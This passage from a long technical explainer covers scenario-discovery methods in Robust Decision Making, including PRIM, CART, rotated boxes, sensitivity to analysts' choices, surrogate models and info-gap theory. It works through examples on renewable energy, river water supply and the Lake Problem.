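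Adding a limit on one more input removes another 30 runs, half of them failures. The box now holds 150 runs, including 135 failures, so density rises to 90 percent while coverage falls to 67.5 percent. Density rises because only half of the removed runs were failures, compared with 83 percent of the runs in the box before the new limit. Coverage can never rise when analysts shrink a box, since removing runs cannot add failures.

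The whole sequence of boxes might look like this:

| Stage of peeling | Runs in box | Failures in box | Coverage | Density | Inputs with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% | 0 |
| Early | 500 | 190 | 95% | 38% | 1 |
| Middle | 300 | 175 | 87.5% | 58% | 2 |
| Late | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% | 3 |
| One more limit | 150 | 135 | 67.5% | 90% | 4 |
| End | 60 | 60 | 30% | 100% | 5 |

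The last column matters because people have to understand the result. A statement with two conditions is easier to remember and dispute than one with six. Researchers usually measure ease of interpretation by counting the boxes and the inputs with limits. These counts are crude because most people grasp a limit on rainfall more easily than a limit on an elasticity, though each counts as one. In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) note that researchers hardly agree on what makes a result interpretable. They cite advice from the 1990s to use at most three or four regions, with two or three uncertainties in each.

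PRIM maximises only density. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, points out that a person considers coverage and simplicity only afterwards, when choosing among the boxes the search has produced. The software plots each box as a point, with coverage on one axis, density on the other, and colour showing how many inputs the box limits. The analyst usually looks for a box beyond which further cuts would lose a lot of coverage for little extra density, or would add another input to the description.

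The best point on the curve depends on how people will use the box. A flood agency that wants a list of dangers to prepare for should prefer high coverage, since its list will leave out any failures outside the box. If the agency will start an expensive project whenever conditions enter the box, it should care more about density, since low density means paying for many false alarms.

If one box misses too many failures, the analyst can search for another. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) gives a made-up example that needs two boxes. One has growth above 0.5 and efficiency below 0.4, and the other has growth between 0.25 and 0.4 and efficiency between 0.6 and 0.9. Before searching again, analysts normally delete the runs in the first box. The second box can then spread across the empty space without losing density, so the two may overlap.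 To discourage this, analysts can instead keep those runs in the table and relabel them as successes.

### Two checks on a box

PRIM can put a limit on an input that has nothing to do with failure. When it compares 18 slices at every cut, some will look useful only because of which runs are in the sample. Analysts have two standard checks for this.

One check is a significance test on each limit. The analyst removes one limit and calculates the density of the larger box, then calculates how often a random draw of the same size from runs with that density would contain at least as many failures as the original box. In the invented example, the box without the fourth limit has a density of 83 percent. Adding the limit leaves 150 runs, of which 135 are failures. If each of 150 runs had an 83 percent chance of failing, 135 or more failures would occur less than 2 percent of the time, so the limit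 probably reflects a real pattern in the model.

Researchers call the result a "quasi-p-value" because it doesn't meet the conditions of an ordinary significance test. PRIM chose the limit because it raised density in these runs, so the limit looks better than it would on new runs. The result also depends on the number of runs, and with enough of them even a limit that hardly matters will pass the test.

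The other check is to repeat the search on resampled data. By default, the EMA Workbench draws ten random halves of the runs and applies PRIM to each. For every half, it finds the boxes closest to the original in coverage and in density, and records which inputs they limit. An input that appears in all ten is less likely to be an accident of the sample. But the check records only the names of the inputs, so it provides little evidence about whether their limits stay in the same place. The halves also come from the same table and share many runs, so ten repetitions are weaker evidence than ten new sets of runs would be.

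Neither check tests the model. If a programmer had typed the wrong sign in an equation, the resulting limits could still be highly significant and appear in every resample.

### The renewable-energy plan

Bryant and Lempert demonstrated the method on a proposal for the United States to get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They used a model from an earlier RAND report, *Impacts on U.S. Energy Expenditures and Greenhouse-Gas Emissions of Increasing Renewable-Energy Use* (Toman, Griffin and Lempert, 2008). To find out when the plan would become unacceptably expensive, they varied nine inputs over 882 runs. The plan was too expensive in 89 of them.

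Bryant later shared the data, and the EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis. Its figures differ slightly from those in the 2010 article because the software chooses slices by a different rule, but the conclusions are the same. The tutorial removes 10 percent of the runs in the box at each cut. Peeling ended with a box of 45 runs, and the plan was too expensive in all of them, which means the box had 100 percent density. However, it covered only 51 percent of the expensive runs and required limits on six inputs.

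The tutorial follows Bryant and Lempert in choosing an earlier box with four limits. This box held 87 runs, of which 67 were too expensive. Its coverage was therefore 75 percent (67/89) and its density 77 percent (67/87). The table shows the tutorial's limits, the results of both checks, and the ranges that Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen list.

| Uncertain input | Range explored | Limit in the box | Quasi-p-value | Resamples that limit it |
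|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass (million tons) | 450 to 1,000 | below 756 | 0.000005 | 100% |
| Elasticity of transport demand | −0.8 to −0.2 | above −0.42 | below 0.000001 | 100% |
| Backstop price of biomass ($ per ton) | 90 to 200 | above 150 | below 0.000001 | 100% |
| Cost of producing biofuel ($ per unit) | 67 to 134 | above 73 | 0.16 | 90% |
| Biofuel yield (gallons per ton) | 80 to 100 | none | – | 20% |
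| Electricity made alongside biofuel (kWh per gallon) | 0 to 2 | none | – | 20% |
| Distribution of feedstock supply | 0 to 1 | none | – | 0% |
| Elasticity of oil supply | 0.2 to 0.6 | none | – | 0% |
| Shift in the oil supply curve | −10% to +10% | none | – | 0% |

Biomass here means plant material for making fuel and electricity, and the backstop price is what more of it costs once the cheap supply runs out. The elasticity of transport demand measures how much people cut back when fuel prices rise. A 10 percent price rise reduces demand by about 2 percent at an elasticity of −0.2 and by about 8 percent at −0.8.

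The two checks give different results for the limit on the cost of producing biofuel. PRIM set this limit in nine of the ten resamples, but the significance test suggests that it may be due to chance. Without the limit, the box holds 95 runs, of which 68 are expensive, a density of 72 percent. If each of the 87 runs in the box with the limit had a 72 percent chance of being expensive, 67 or more would be expensive about 16 percent of the time.

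The limit excluded only futures in which biofuel was very cheap to make, and it removed just eight runs from the box, seven of which were not too expensive. It raised density by five percentage points, which was hardly worth a fourth condition, so the tutorial drops it. Dropping it raises coverage slightly, to 76 percent.

Officials could discuss the remaining three limits as a single statement: the plan costs too much if cheap biomass is scarce, further biomass is expensive, and people keep buying fuel as prices rise. RAND's summary of the 2008 report is consistent with this, saying that meeting the target without a large rise in spending requires significant progress in biomass production and renewable technology. The box is more specific, so officials could use it to track the supply and price of biomass as signposts, or look for ways to relax the fuel target when biomass is short.

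Inside the final box, which is defined by three conditions, the plan was too expensive in 72 percent of runs, compared with 2.7 percent outside it. But the box missed 21 of the 89 expensive runs. When the tutorial searched the 787 runs outside the box for a second box, the best candidate had a density of 35 percent, below the required 80. PRIM could therefore find no simple description of the remaining expensive runs, and anyone who used the three conditions as a complete list of dangers would overlook them.

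### Decision trees

Some analysts use Classification and Regression Trees (CART), which Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. CART first splits all the runs into two groups at some value of one input, such as rainfall above or below 400 millimetres. It then keeps splitting each group, often on a different input, until the groups are nearly pure or too small to divide. Each final group is a box, and its limits are the splits that led to it.

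CART chooses splits using a measure called Gini impurity. If a share *f* of the runs in a group fail, the impurity is 1 − *f*² − (1 − *f*)². It is 0 when all the runs have the same result and 0.5 when half of them fail. In the invented example, where 200 of 1,000 runs fail, the impurity starts at 1 − 0.2² − 0.8², or 0.32. Suppose a split on rainfall puts 180 failures in a group of 400 runs and the other 20 in a group of 600. The groups' impurities are 0.495 and 0.064, and their average, weighted by group size, is 0.24, so the split reduces impurity by 0.08. CART tries every available split and takes the one that reduces impurity the most.

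CART is "greedy" because it chooses the split with the largest immediate gain, even if one with a smaller gain would have allowed better splits later. PRIM also considers only one move at a time, but its moves are much smaller. However, CART divides up the whole table in a single pass, without anyone having to choose from a curve, and it can handle more than two kinds of result, such as cheap, acceptable and ruinous.

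The EMA Workbench tutorial also applies CART to the renewable-energy data, producing a tree that ends in eight groups. The group with the highest density contains the runs with a demand elasticity above −0.32 and a backstop price above $148, and 54 of its 84 runs were too expensive. In a neighbouring group, with somewhat more responsive demand and a backstop price above $171, 20 of 46 runs were too expensive. Together the two groups contain 83 percent of all the expensive runs, and their combined density is 57 percent.

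None of CART's eight groups has a limit on the supply of cheap biomass, although this was one of the three conditions in PRIM's box. The settings are at least part of the reason. The tutorial requires every group to contain at least 5 percent of the runs, or 44. CART's most important group has 84 runs, too few to split into two groups of that size, so CART could not have divided it by biomass supply however much that input mattered there. Someone who saw only the tree might conclude that biomass supply was irrelevant.

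Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen repeat an earlier RAND finding that neither algorithm is better in general. CART can produce boxes with uneven shapes, or more boxes than people can take in. PRIM can restrict too many inputs or enclose two separate clusters of failures in one box. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen suggest using both algorithms and combining the results. Other researchers have since compared the algorithms on artificial data.

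### Failures that do not fit in a box

Each side of a box sets a limit on one input, regardless of the values of the others. A box works well when failure depends on several inputs each passing a threshold, as with the three dry conditions in the water plan. It works less well when one input can make up for another.

Suppose two inputs, such as demand growth and the loss of supply, each vary evenly between 0 and 1, and a plan fails whenever they add up to more than 1. On a chart, the failures fill the triangle above a diagonal line. A box that requires both inputs to exceed 0.3 contains 82 percent of the failures (its coverage), and 84 percent of the cases inside it are failures (its density). Raising both limits to 0.5 increases density to 100 percent but cuts coverage to 50 percent. Both boxes also misleadingly suggest that each input has its own danger level, when failure depends on the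 total.

*Improving scenario discovery using orthogonal rotations* (Dalal, Han and colleagues, 2013) addresses this by rotating the axes before running PRIM. The method, called PCA-PRIM, chooses the rotation using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions in which a set of points varies most. In the example, the failures vary most along the diagonal edge of the triangle. After the rotation, one axis runs along that edge and the other measures the sum of the two inputs. PRIM can then describe every failure with a single limit on the sum, without including any successes.

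Most rotated limits are less simple, because each new axis is a weighted mixture of inputs and the weights are rarely equal. ter Horst and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a rule of this kind: 0.6 × GDP growth − 0.4 × fuel price + 1.2 × investment risk must be no more than 2.5. A fuel expert can judge whether a price of $150 is plausible but has no comparable way to judge the mixture. The online guide Uncertain Futures describes one remedy, which is to rotate only within groups of similar inputs, so that a new axis might combine several costs but would never combine costs with rainfall. Researchers have also asked users whether they prefer rotated boxes to ordinary ones.

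PCA-PRIM also applies the same rotation everywhere, so it cannot follow a boundary that slopes in different directions in different parts of the chart. *Thinking Outside the Box*, a master's thesis by ter Horst (2025), quotes Dalal and colleagues' own list of shapes that the method handles poorly: "a regular pentagon, a ring, a circle, or some strange concave shape". Rotating a circle changes nothing, and a box around a ring must include the successes in the middle.

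Curved regions become harder to describe with a box as more inputs matter. With two inputs, a circle fills 79 percent of the smallest square that contains it. With three, a ball fills 52 percent of its cube, and with five, the equivalent shape fills 16 percent. So if the failures formed a round region in five inputs, a box containing all of them would consist mostly of successes.

Another problem is that PRIM always makes the best next cut, so it can miss a better sequence of cuts. *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* (Kwakkel and Cunningham, 2016) describes this as hill climbing. Suppose a plan fails when two inputs are both high or both low, but succeeds when one is high and the other low. Half the runs in any thin slice along the edge are then failures, as in the whole table, so no first cut is better than another. Chance differences in the sample determine where PRIM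 begins. It may settle on either cluster of failures, and the analyst has to search again to find the other.

Several small boxes can approximate almost any shape, but each one adds another set of limits for people to understand. More boxes may not help, because the boundary between success and failure is often blurred. Ter Horst and colleagues note that some models include random events, so the same inputs can succeed in one run and fail in the next. In others, a tiny change in an input can abruptly change the system's behavior. A density of 75 percent might therefore mean that the box has the wrong shape, that it leaves out an input that matters, or that success and failure are mixed there. Analysts can sometimes tell these apart by plotting the runs with the box drawn over them. If the successes inside the box gather in one corner, its shape is probably wrong. If they are scattered throughout,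 tighter limits on the same inputs will not remove them.

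## Computer tests: how much the findings depend on the analyst's choices

The choice of algorithm can change the findings. In the renewable-energy study, PRIM's box included a limit on the supply of cheap biomass and CART's did not. Analysts also choose the ranges to sample, the measure of robustness and the threshold between success and failure. Researchers have tested these choices by changing one and repeating the analysis to see whether the limits of the box or the ranking of the plans changes.

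### Changing the algorithm

The cleanest way to test an algorithm is to see whether it finds a known shape hidden in artificial data. Lempert, Bryant and Bankes did this at RAND in 2008 to compare PRIM with CART. As ter Horst and colleagues recount, they built four test cases from tapered and intersecting barrels, with three inputs and with ten. CART tended to produce too many boxes. Dalal and colleagues later tested rotated PRIM on ten artificial data sets designed so that their failures would not line up with the inputs. Because each group designed its own cases, often with a particular algorithm in mind, nobody could compare the results across studies.

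ter Horst and colleagues therefore proposed a shared library of eight shapes, and tried out two of them with 10,000 points each. They blurred the edges by relabelling some points just outside each shape as failures. They also included HHCART(D), a version of CART that can cut at an angle.

| Shape | Algorithm | Coverage | Density | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 79% | 80% | 1 |
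| Tilted rectangle | CART | 70% | 86% | 3 |
| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 80% | 84% | 2 |
| Barbell | PRIM | 68% | 93% | 2 |
| Barbell | CART | 77% | 90% | 4 |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 88% | 79% | 1 |

HHCART(D) should have found the rectangle easily, because four slanted lines describe it exactly. It missed those lines because it tries only a few directions at each step and chooses the cut that gives the largest immediate improvement. Its single region for the barbell also needed four conditions, each combining both inputs. The researchers concluded that PRIM is still the best choice for scenario discovery, mainly because its results are the easiest to read.

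The scores differ by up to 20 percentage points, partly because the analysts picked each PRIM box by hand from its curve and tuned the settings of the trees. The test was also easier than the water plan, with 10,000 points and two inputs instead of 200 runs and six uncertain inputs. It is therefore weak evidence of whether two algorithms will identify the same inputs when runs are scarce, which was the problem in the biomass case. Running both algorithms takes little extra work, and a condition that only one of them finds deserves a closer look.

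### Changing the ranges

The choice of ranges alone can determine which plan looks safer. In an invented example, plan A fails when a river's inflow is below 11 units, and plan B fails when it is above 18, perhaps because B leaves too little room for floodwater. The analysts sample inflow evenly across the range they choose.

| Range sampled | Plan A fails in | Plan B fails in | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
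| 8 to 20 | 3/12, or 25% | 2/12, or 17% | B |
| 10 to 20 | 1/10, or 10% | 2/10, or 20% | A |

The plans and the river are the same in both rows, which differ only in whether the analysts chose to include inflows between 8 and 10. They might start the range at 10 if they rely on the past century's records, or at 8 if they include evidence of older droughts.

The statement "plan A fails when inflow is below 11" is true in both rows. But with several inputs, the statement itself can change, because PRIM's cuts depend on the share of failures in the sample.

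The ranges analysts choose also affect which input looks most important. Suppose a shortage equals demand minus inflow, and the analysts vary inflow over 12 units and demand over 4. The variance of an evenly sampled input is the square of its range divided by 12, which gives 12 for inflow and 1.33 for demand. Inflow then accounts for 90 percent of the variance in the shortage. If the analysts narrow inflow's range to 4 units, the two inputs matter equally, and an agency that had planned to monitor only inflow should monitor demand just as closely.

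Analysts also usually sample inputs independently. If a plan fails only when inflow is in its lowest quarter and demand is in its highest quarter, it fails in one future in 16 under independent sampling. If those two conditions always occur together because droughts drive up demand, the plan fails in one future in four.

RDM analysts have generally hoped that the robustness of a decision does not depend on how they generate the futures, as long as they spread them evenly over a wide enough range. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, call this assumption "scenario neutrality" and note that several researchers have shown that it may not hold.

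Quinn, Hadjimichael and colleagues (2020), in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, tested it on the Colorado River Basin, where federal planners later had to choose river flows for their own plan. Hundreds of people and organisations hold rights to the river's water. The researchers assessed how vulnerable these users were under four sets of river conditions:

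- an even spread around recent history
- conditions based on climate projections
- conditions based on reconstructions of the river's distant past
- an even spread covering all of the other three

The most influential factors and the ranking of users by robustness differed between the sets. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that the distribution of shortages among users and the choice of factors to monitor could "vary starkly". This is a serious problem for signposts, since an agency could spend years monitoring a quantity that looked important only because of how the analyst drew the sample.

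Results for a reservoir system in Ethiopia also depended on the analysts' choices. The analysts repeated the RDM procedure with even and bell-shaped distributions, each over ordinary and extended ranges. Extending the ranges lowered the robustness scores, and the choice of distribution could change the conditions that scenario discovery identified. They recommended sampling evenly over extended ranges. This helps to find failures, but it does not make the percentages any fairer, and wide ranges can favour one kind of plan over another. In a 2012 airport-planning experiment by Kwakkel and colleagues, a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the futures covered a narrow range of demand, but the adaptive plan won when they covered a wide range. RDM studies often recommend adaptive plans, and part of the case for adapting may come from the width of the ranges.

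*Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020), which describes the airport experiment, also reports a separate test that found much less disruption. The test used the Lake Problem, a standard imaginary case in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. The model has five uncertain inputs, such as how fast the lake removes pollution naturally, and the lake can change abruptly once pollution passes a threshold. The researchers tested 4,611 plans on 18,000 futures, divided into 300 sets of 20 to 100. Some sets covered the inputs' ranges evenly, some clustered around four contrasting futures, and some followed a line from the worst conditions to the best.

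Switching from one kind of set of futures to another generally changed a plan's robustness score by more than 10 percent. But the scores of all the plans usually shifted in a similar way, so their ranking hardly changed. The number of futures in a set also made little difference to the ranking.

This conflicts less with the Colorado results than it seems to. All 300 sets came from the same outer ranges, so the researchers never tried the equivalent of moving the lower limit from 8 to 10. They also measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two rankings order each pair of plans. It is 1 when the rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. With 4,611 plans there are about 10.6 million pairs, so even a tau of 0.9 would leave some 530,000 pairs in a different order (if there were no ties). A manager cares mostly about the few plans at the top, and a high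 tau does not guarantee that those keep their ranks. McPhail and colleagues expect their specific results to apply only to this case.

### Changing the robustness measure

Wald's, Savage's and the other rules can each favour a different plan, both in small tables and in full-sized models. McPhail and colleagues list eight earlier studies in which the plans' relative robustness depended on the measure used, including Herman and colleagues (2015) and Giuliani and Castelletti (2016).

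The Lake Problem test used 11 measures, and a few of them caused most of the exceptions to its reassuring result. One was the best-case measure, which scores each plan by its best result in any future. The researchers applied it to reliability, the share of years in which pollution stays below the threshold. Almost every plan reaches 100 percent in some future, so nearly all tie for first. A plan whose best result slips to 99 percent in another set of futures therefore falls behind thousands of others.

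Three more exceptions measure how spread out a plan's results are. McPhail and colleagues had already found in 2018 that these three ranked plans very differently from the other measures, even on identical futures. One of them, "undesirable deviations", adds up how far a plan's results fall below its own median. Suppose plan E yields 20 in each of three futures, while plan F yields 50, 60 and 90. E never falls below its median, so it gets the best possible score, 0. F falls 10 below its median in one future, so it scores worse, although it is better than E in every future.

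Such a measure can be useful to someone who values predictability above all, but few people would guess from the word "robust" that plan E could score best on it. In the Lake Problem, at least, the parties would gain more from agreeing on a sensible measure than from arguing about how to spread the futures within agreed ranges. They can also calculate several measures from the same runs with almost no extra computation, and then discuss any plan whose rank depends on the measure.

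### Moving the line between success and failure

The inflow example assumed that plan A fails below 11. Suppose plan A meets all demand when inflow is 14 or more, and falls short by one unit for every unit below that. It then fails below 11 only if the parties tolerate a shortage of up to 3 units. If they tolerate only 1 unit, it fails below 13, which is 42 percent of the range from 8 to 20. If they tolerate 5, it fails below 9, which is 8 percent of the range. Plan B still fails in 17 percent, so B looks safer under the two stricter standards and A looks safer under the loosest.

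The causes of failure that a search identifies can also change with the size of shortage that counts as failure. If growth in demand can add at most 2 units to a shortage, it can push a plan past a limit of 1 unit by itself, but not past a limit of 5 without a drought. A search for small shortages may therefore identify demand as the cause, while a search for large ones identifies drought.

In *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests*, Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues (2020) studied how the standard for acceptable water shortages affects findings in the part of the Upper Colorado basin within the state of Colorado. The state's water model represents more than 400 individual users and facilities there, along with 65 groups of smaller ones. The researchers varied the size and frequency of the shortages that each user would accept.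 Robustness varied significantly between users. The standard affected both a given user's robustness and the factors behind the failures.

A single figure for the whole basin would hide differences between users. Colorado gives priority to the oldest water rights, and the Shoshone Power Plant has a 1902 right to about 68 percent of the median flow there. The plant returns nearly all of this water to the river, where rafters and other downstream users benefit from it. When the plant shuts for repairs, as it did in 2007 and 2019, nobody has to honour its right, and upstream users may be able to take the water instead. A closure can therefore relieve a shortage for some users while causing one for others.

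The failure conditions that analysts find can also depend on how they combine several goals. Shortridge and Guikema (2016), in *Scenario Discovery with Multiple Criteria*, compared ways of handling multiple goals for planned water projects in Ethiopia's Lake Tana basin. Common methods of producing a single score could obscure what was causing which problem. Searching for failures on each goal separately was more informative, but it also produces more boxes for people to read.

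### Would a second analysis find the same box?

Even analysts who agree on all four choices may get different boxes, because each will draw a different random sample of runs. Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, a paper written with Klemens Böhm at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, proposed measuring this as "consistency". Two analysts study the same simulator with the same algorithm and the same number of runs, and then compare their boxes:

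**Consistency** = volume that lies in both boxes ÷ volume that lies in at least one of them

If one analyst's box covers inflows from 8 to 11 and the other's covers 8 to 12, the boxes share 3 of the 4 units they cover, so consistency is 75 percent. Consistency falls quickly as boxes restrict more inputs. If one box lies inside the other and spans 90 percent of its range on each of eight inputs, consistency is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent.

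Arzamasov and Böhm tested PRIM on 32 mathematical functions and one small simulation of an electricity grid. They repeated each analysis 50 times with new data. With 400 runs, PRIM's average consistency was 43 percent, so two analysts' boxes typically shared less than half of their combined volume. Quadrupling the number of runs raised average consistency only to 47 percent.

In 19 of the systems some inputs had no effect, and with 400 runs PRIM put limits on an average of about 2.8 more inputs than mattered. These figures somewhat understate how well PRIM works in normal use, because the researchers always took the densest box, at the end of peeling. An analyst would normally choose an earlier box and drop its weakest limits. But the figures suggest that the exact edges of a box are not very reliable when it is based on one sample of a few hundred runs.

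Kwakkel and Cunningham had proposed a way to keep PRIM from getting stuck. Their method applies PRIM to many random resamples, each with a random selection of inputs, and keeps the boxes that no other box beats on both coverage and density. It hardly helped in the Karlsruhe tests, where consistency with 400 runs was 42 percent. However, the original paper had not stated all the method's settings, so Arzamasov and Böhm had to choose the rest themselves.

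### Training a stand-in for the simulator

The obvious cure for an unstable box is more runs, but a complex simulator may take hours over each one. Arzamasov and Böhm instead trained a second, much faster model to imitate the simulator. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Their procedure has four steps:

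1. Run the simulator a few hundred times and label each run as usual.
2. Train the random forest to predict the label from the inputs.
3. Draw 100,000 new combinations of inputs and let the forest label them.
4. Apply PRIM to these 100,000 points, leaving out the original runs.

This helps, even though no new information about the simulator enters after step 1, because of how PRIM uses data. With 400 runs, its first cut compares slices of only 20 runs each. In one of the test systems, 8 percent of all futures fail and three of the five inputs are irrelevant, so a slice along an irrelevant input should also contain 8 percent failures. But the typical error in a share estimated from 20 runs is √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 20), or about 6 percentage points, and nearly one such slice in five will contain no failures. PRIM is then likely to cut off that slice and report a meaningless limit on that input.

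The forest learns from all 400 runs, so one empty slice is less likely to distort its estimates. The measured error for a slice of this kind fell from about 6 percentage points to 1.4. The forest was more accurate for nine of the ten slices that PRIM could have removed first.

The averages over all 33 systems show how much this improved the boxes. The first row gives the area under the curve of density against coverage. A larger area means that PRIM offers better combinations of the two.

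| Average result | PRIM, 400 runs | PRIM, 1,600 runs | PRIM with stand-in, 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 41.3 | 49.1 | 48.7 |
| Density of the last box | 81% | 91% | 91% |
| Inputs with limits | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Consistency | 43% | 47% | 53% |

With the stand-in, 400 runs gave results about as good as 1,600 runs without it. The drop from nearly eight limits to fewer than four may matter even more than the reduction in runs, because people have to read the result.

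The gains were less even on the electricity grid, the only real simulation in the test. The stand-in improved coverage and density at every sample size, but it made the boxes less consistent when there were few runs and more consistent only above 800 runs. The researchers attribute the lower consistency to its smaller boxes, which overlap less. With or without the stand-in, PRIM needed limits on 10 to 12 inputs, far too many for a short statement. The average saving of 75 percent is therefore a weak guide to what an analyst will save with any particular simulator.

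A stand-in also adds an error of its own. Let μ be the true share of failures in a slice, μᵃ the share according to the forest, and k the number of points the forest has labelled there. The expected squared error for a given forest is:

(μ − μᵃ)² + μᵃ(1 − μᵃ) ÷ k

Labelling more points shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. Suppose the true share is 8 percent but the forest's predictions put it at 12 percent. With 5,000 labelled points, the second term almost vanishes, but the estimate is still 4 percentage points too high. The stand-in is still more accurate than 20 real runs in the slice, which have a typical error of 6 percentage points, but more than about 45 real runs would be more accurate than the stand-in.

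Mistakes are most likely in regions the original runs missed. If a plan fails in a small region of futures and none of the 400 runs fell there, the forest will probably label the whole region a success, and PRIM will then find no failures there among its 100,000 points. A significance test on that many points would also be worthless.

Analysts can guard against this by calculating coverage and density on fresh runs of the real simulator. Arzamasov and Böhm did so with 10,000 test points per system, which is too many for a slow simulator. A few dozen runs inside the box and near its edges would still reveal a large error. Random forests are also hard to interpret, so a manager who cannot inspect the simulator would now depend on a second model with the same problem.

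### Choosing where to run the model next

Stand-ins can also help analysts decide which runs are worth doing. Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, which studies whether planting more greenery in Copenhagen would reduce stress. They begin with an even sample and apply PRIM. They then use a stand-in called a Gaussian process, which predicts each result mainly from the nearest known ones, to help choose a new point inside the box or on its border. They rebuild the box after each new run.

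A rule of thumb for judging whether the first sample is large enough uses J = n^(1/k), where n is the number of runs and k is the number of uncertain inputs. J is the number of values per input that a regular grid of the same size would have, and the suggested minimum is between 1.5 and 3. The water plan's 200 runs over six inputs give a J of 2.4, and the renewable-energy study's 882 runs over nine inputs give 2.1. The suggested minimum is a subjective judgement, and the number of runs needed varies widely across its range. With nine inputs, a J of 1.5 needs 39 runs and a J of 3 needs 19,683.

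Concentrating runs around a box should help locate its edges more precisely, which was a weakness of PRIM in the Karlsruhe tests. But runs near a known cluster of failures do little to reveal a second cluster elsewhere. Deliberately uneven sampling also means that the share of runs that fail no longer describes even the chosen ranges, so analysts who want to report percentages must keep the original sample or reweight the runs.

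There are now enough methods that researchers have begun to classify them. ter Horst and colleagues cite a 2025 taxonomy by Bonham and two colleagues, who treat scenario discovery as one form of "vulnerability analysis" and sort the methods by purpose. Some of the newer methods distinguish several kinds of outcome instead of only success and failure. Others use logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of failure changes with each input, though its advantages over PRIM are still unclear. Analysts have been slow to adopt most of these refinements. The main exception is Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen's slice-choosing rule, which spread because the most popular software made it the default.

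None of these tests changes the simulator's equations. Ross (2026) comes closer to doing so in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, a study of decarbonisation. The model is a table of scores for how strongly each factor, such as a policy or a technology, promotes or hinders the others. In one type of run, Ross treats the scores as uncertain and samples them, which can reveal outcomes that are rare under the central table but plausible under others. Other types add a one-off shock, or switch to a different table and different shocks together. Ross warns that the numerical differences between these types do not measure the effect of any single change, because each type combines several.

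## Comparisons with other planning methods

RDM analysts look for failure across ranges of futures, so their results can depend on the limits chosen for those ranges. Some other planners start from a best estimate and work outwards, some use an algorithm to generate plans before testing them, and some follow an action through time until it is no longer good enough. Researchers who applied several of these methods to the same problem did not always arrive at the same plan.

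### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for decisions in which nobody can supply reliable probabilities or identify a realistic worst case. The analyst takes the best available estimate and works out how wrong it could be before a plan misses its requirement (Ben-Haim, *Info-Gap Decision Theory*, 2019).

The analyst first discards any plan that would miss the requirement even if the estimate were right. For each remaining plan, the analyst considers values further and further from the estimate until one of them makes the plan fail. The distance reached is the plan's margin, which Ben-Haim calls its robustness:

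α*(d) = max { α ≥ 0 : r(d, u) ≥ r_c for every u in U(α, ũ) }

Here d is the plan, u is the uncertain input and ũ is the best estimate of u. U(α, ũ) is the set of all values of u within a distance α of ũ. The plan's performance is r(d, u), and r_c is the lowest performance the parties will accept.

In the earlier example of an invented river, plan A fails when inflow is below 11 units and plan B fails when it is above 18. With a best estimate of 15, A's margin is 4 and B's is 3, so an info-gap analyst prefers A. Unlike a count of failures, this result does not depend on where the range of inflows begins.

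The margin depends on what result the managers require. Plan A needs 14 units to meet all demand, so at an inflow of 15 it should have 1 unit to spare. If the managers insist on that spare unit, the plan has no margin. If they tolerate a shortage of 1 unit, the margin is 2, and if they tolerate a shortage of 5, it is 6. Ben-Haim considers this trade-off one of the main things a decision-maker should see, because a plan chosen for its predicted result has no protection against errors in the prediction.

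The Melbourne mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, argues that under deep uncertainty the estimate may be little better than a wild guess, in which case there is no reason to expect the truth to lie near it. Yet the info-gap search stops at the first failure it meets, so conditions farther from the estimate have no effect on the margin.

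The river example illustrates his point. A third plan that failed only when inflow was between 16 and 16.5 would have a margin of 1 and rank last, even though it would fail in only 4 percent of the range from 8 to 20, compared with 25 percent for A and 17 percent for B. Moving the estimate from 15 to 14 also reverses the order of A and B, whose margins become 3 and 4. An analyst using info-gap theory still has to choose the centre of the range, though not its ends.

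Sniedovich adds that the formula is old. Engineers call it the radius of stability and use it to study small disturbances. He also regards it as a version of Wald's rule, since a plan's margin depends on its worst result within each neighbourhood. Ben-Haim accepts some similarity to Wald's rule but replies that the two methods require different judgements. A planner using Wald's rule has to name the worst future, which is usually rare and poorly understood, while one using info-gap theory names the worst tolerable outcome. A water manager probably does know more about tolerable shortages than about the worst possible drought.

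Ben-Haim answers the charge of looking only near the estimate by arguing that α has no upper limit, so a plan with a large margin stays acceptable across a wide range of conditions. This argument is weak when the margins are 4 and 3, but good when they are large. A plan with a margin of 7 around an estimate of 15 would remain acceptable at every inflow from 8 to 22, so a poor estimate would hardly matter.

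Some users of info-gap decision theory have tried to repair it. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, quotes a 2009 paper in which Jim Hall and a co-author assumed that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. That assumption would justify searching nearby first, but it is a belief about probabilities, which the theory was supposed to do without. The margin seems most useful to people who trust their estimate more than the alternatives, and their uncertainty is milder than the kind the theory is said to handle.

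### Many-objective RDM and the lake

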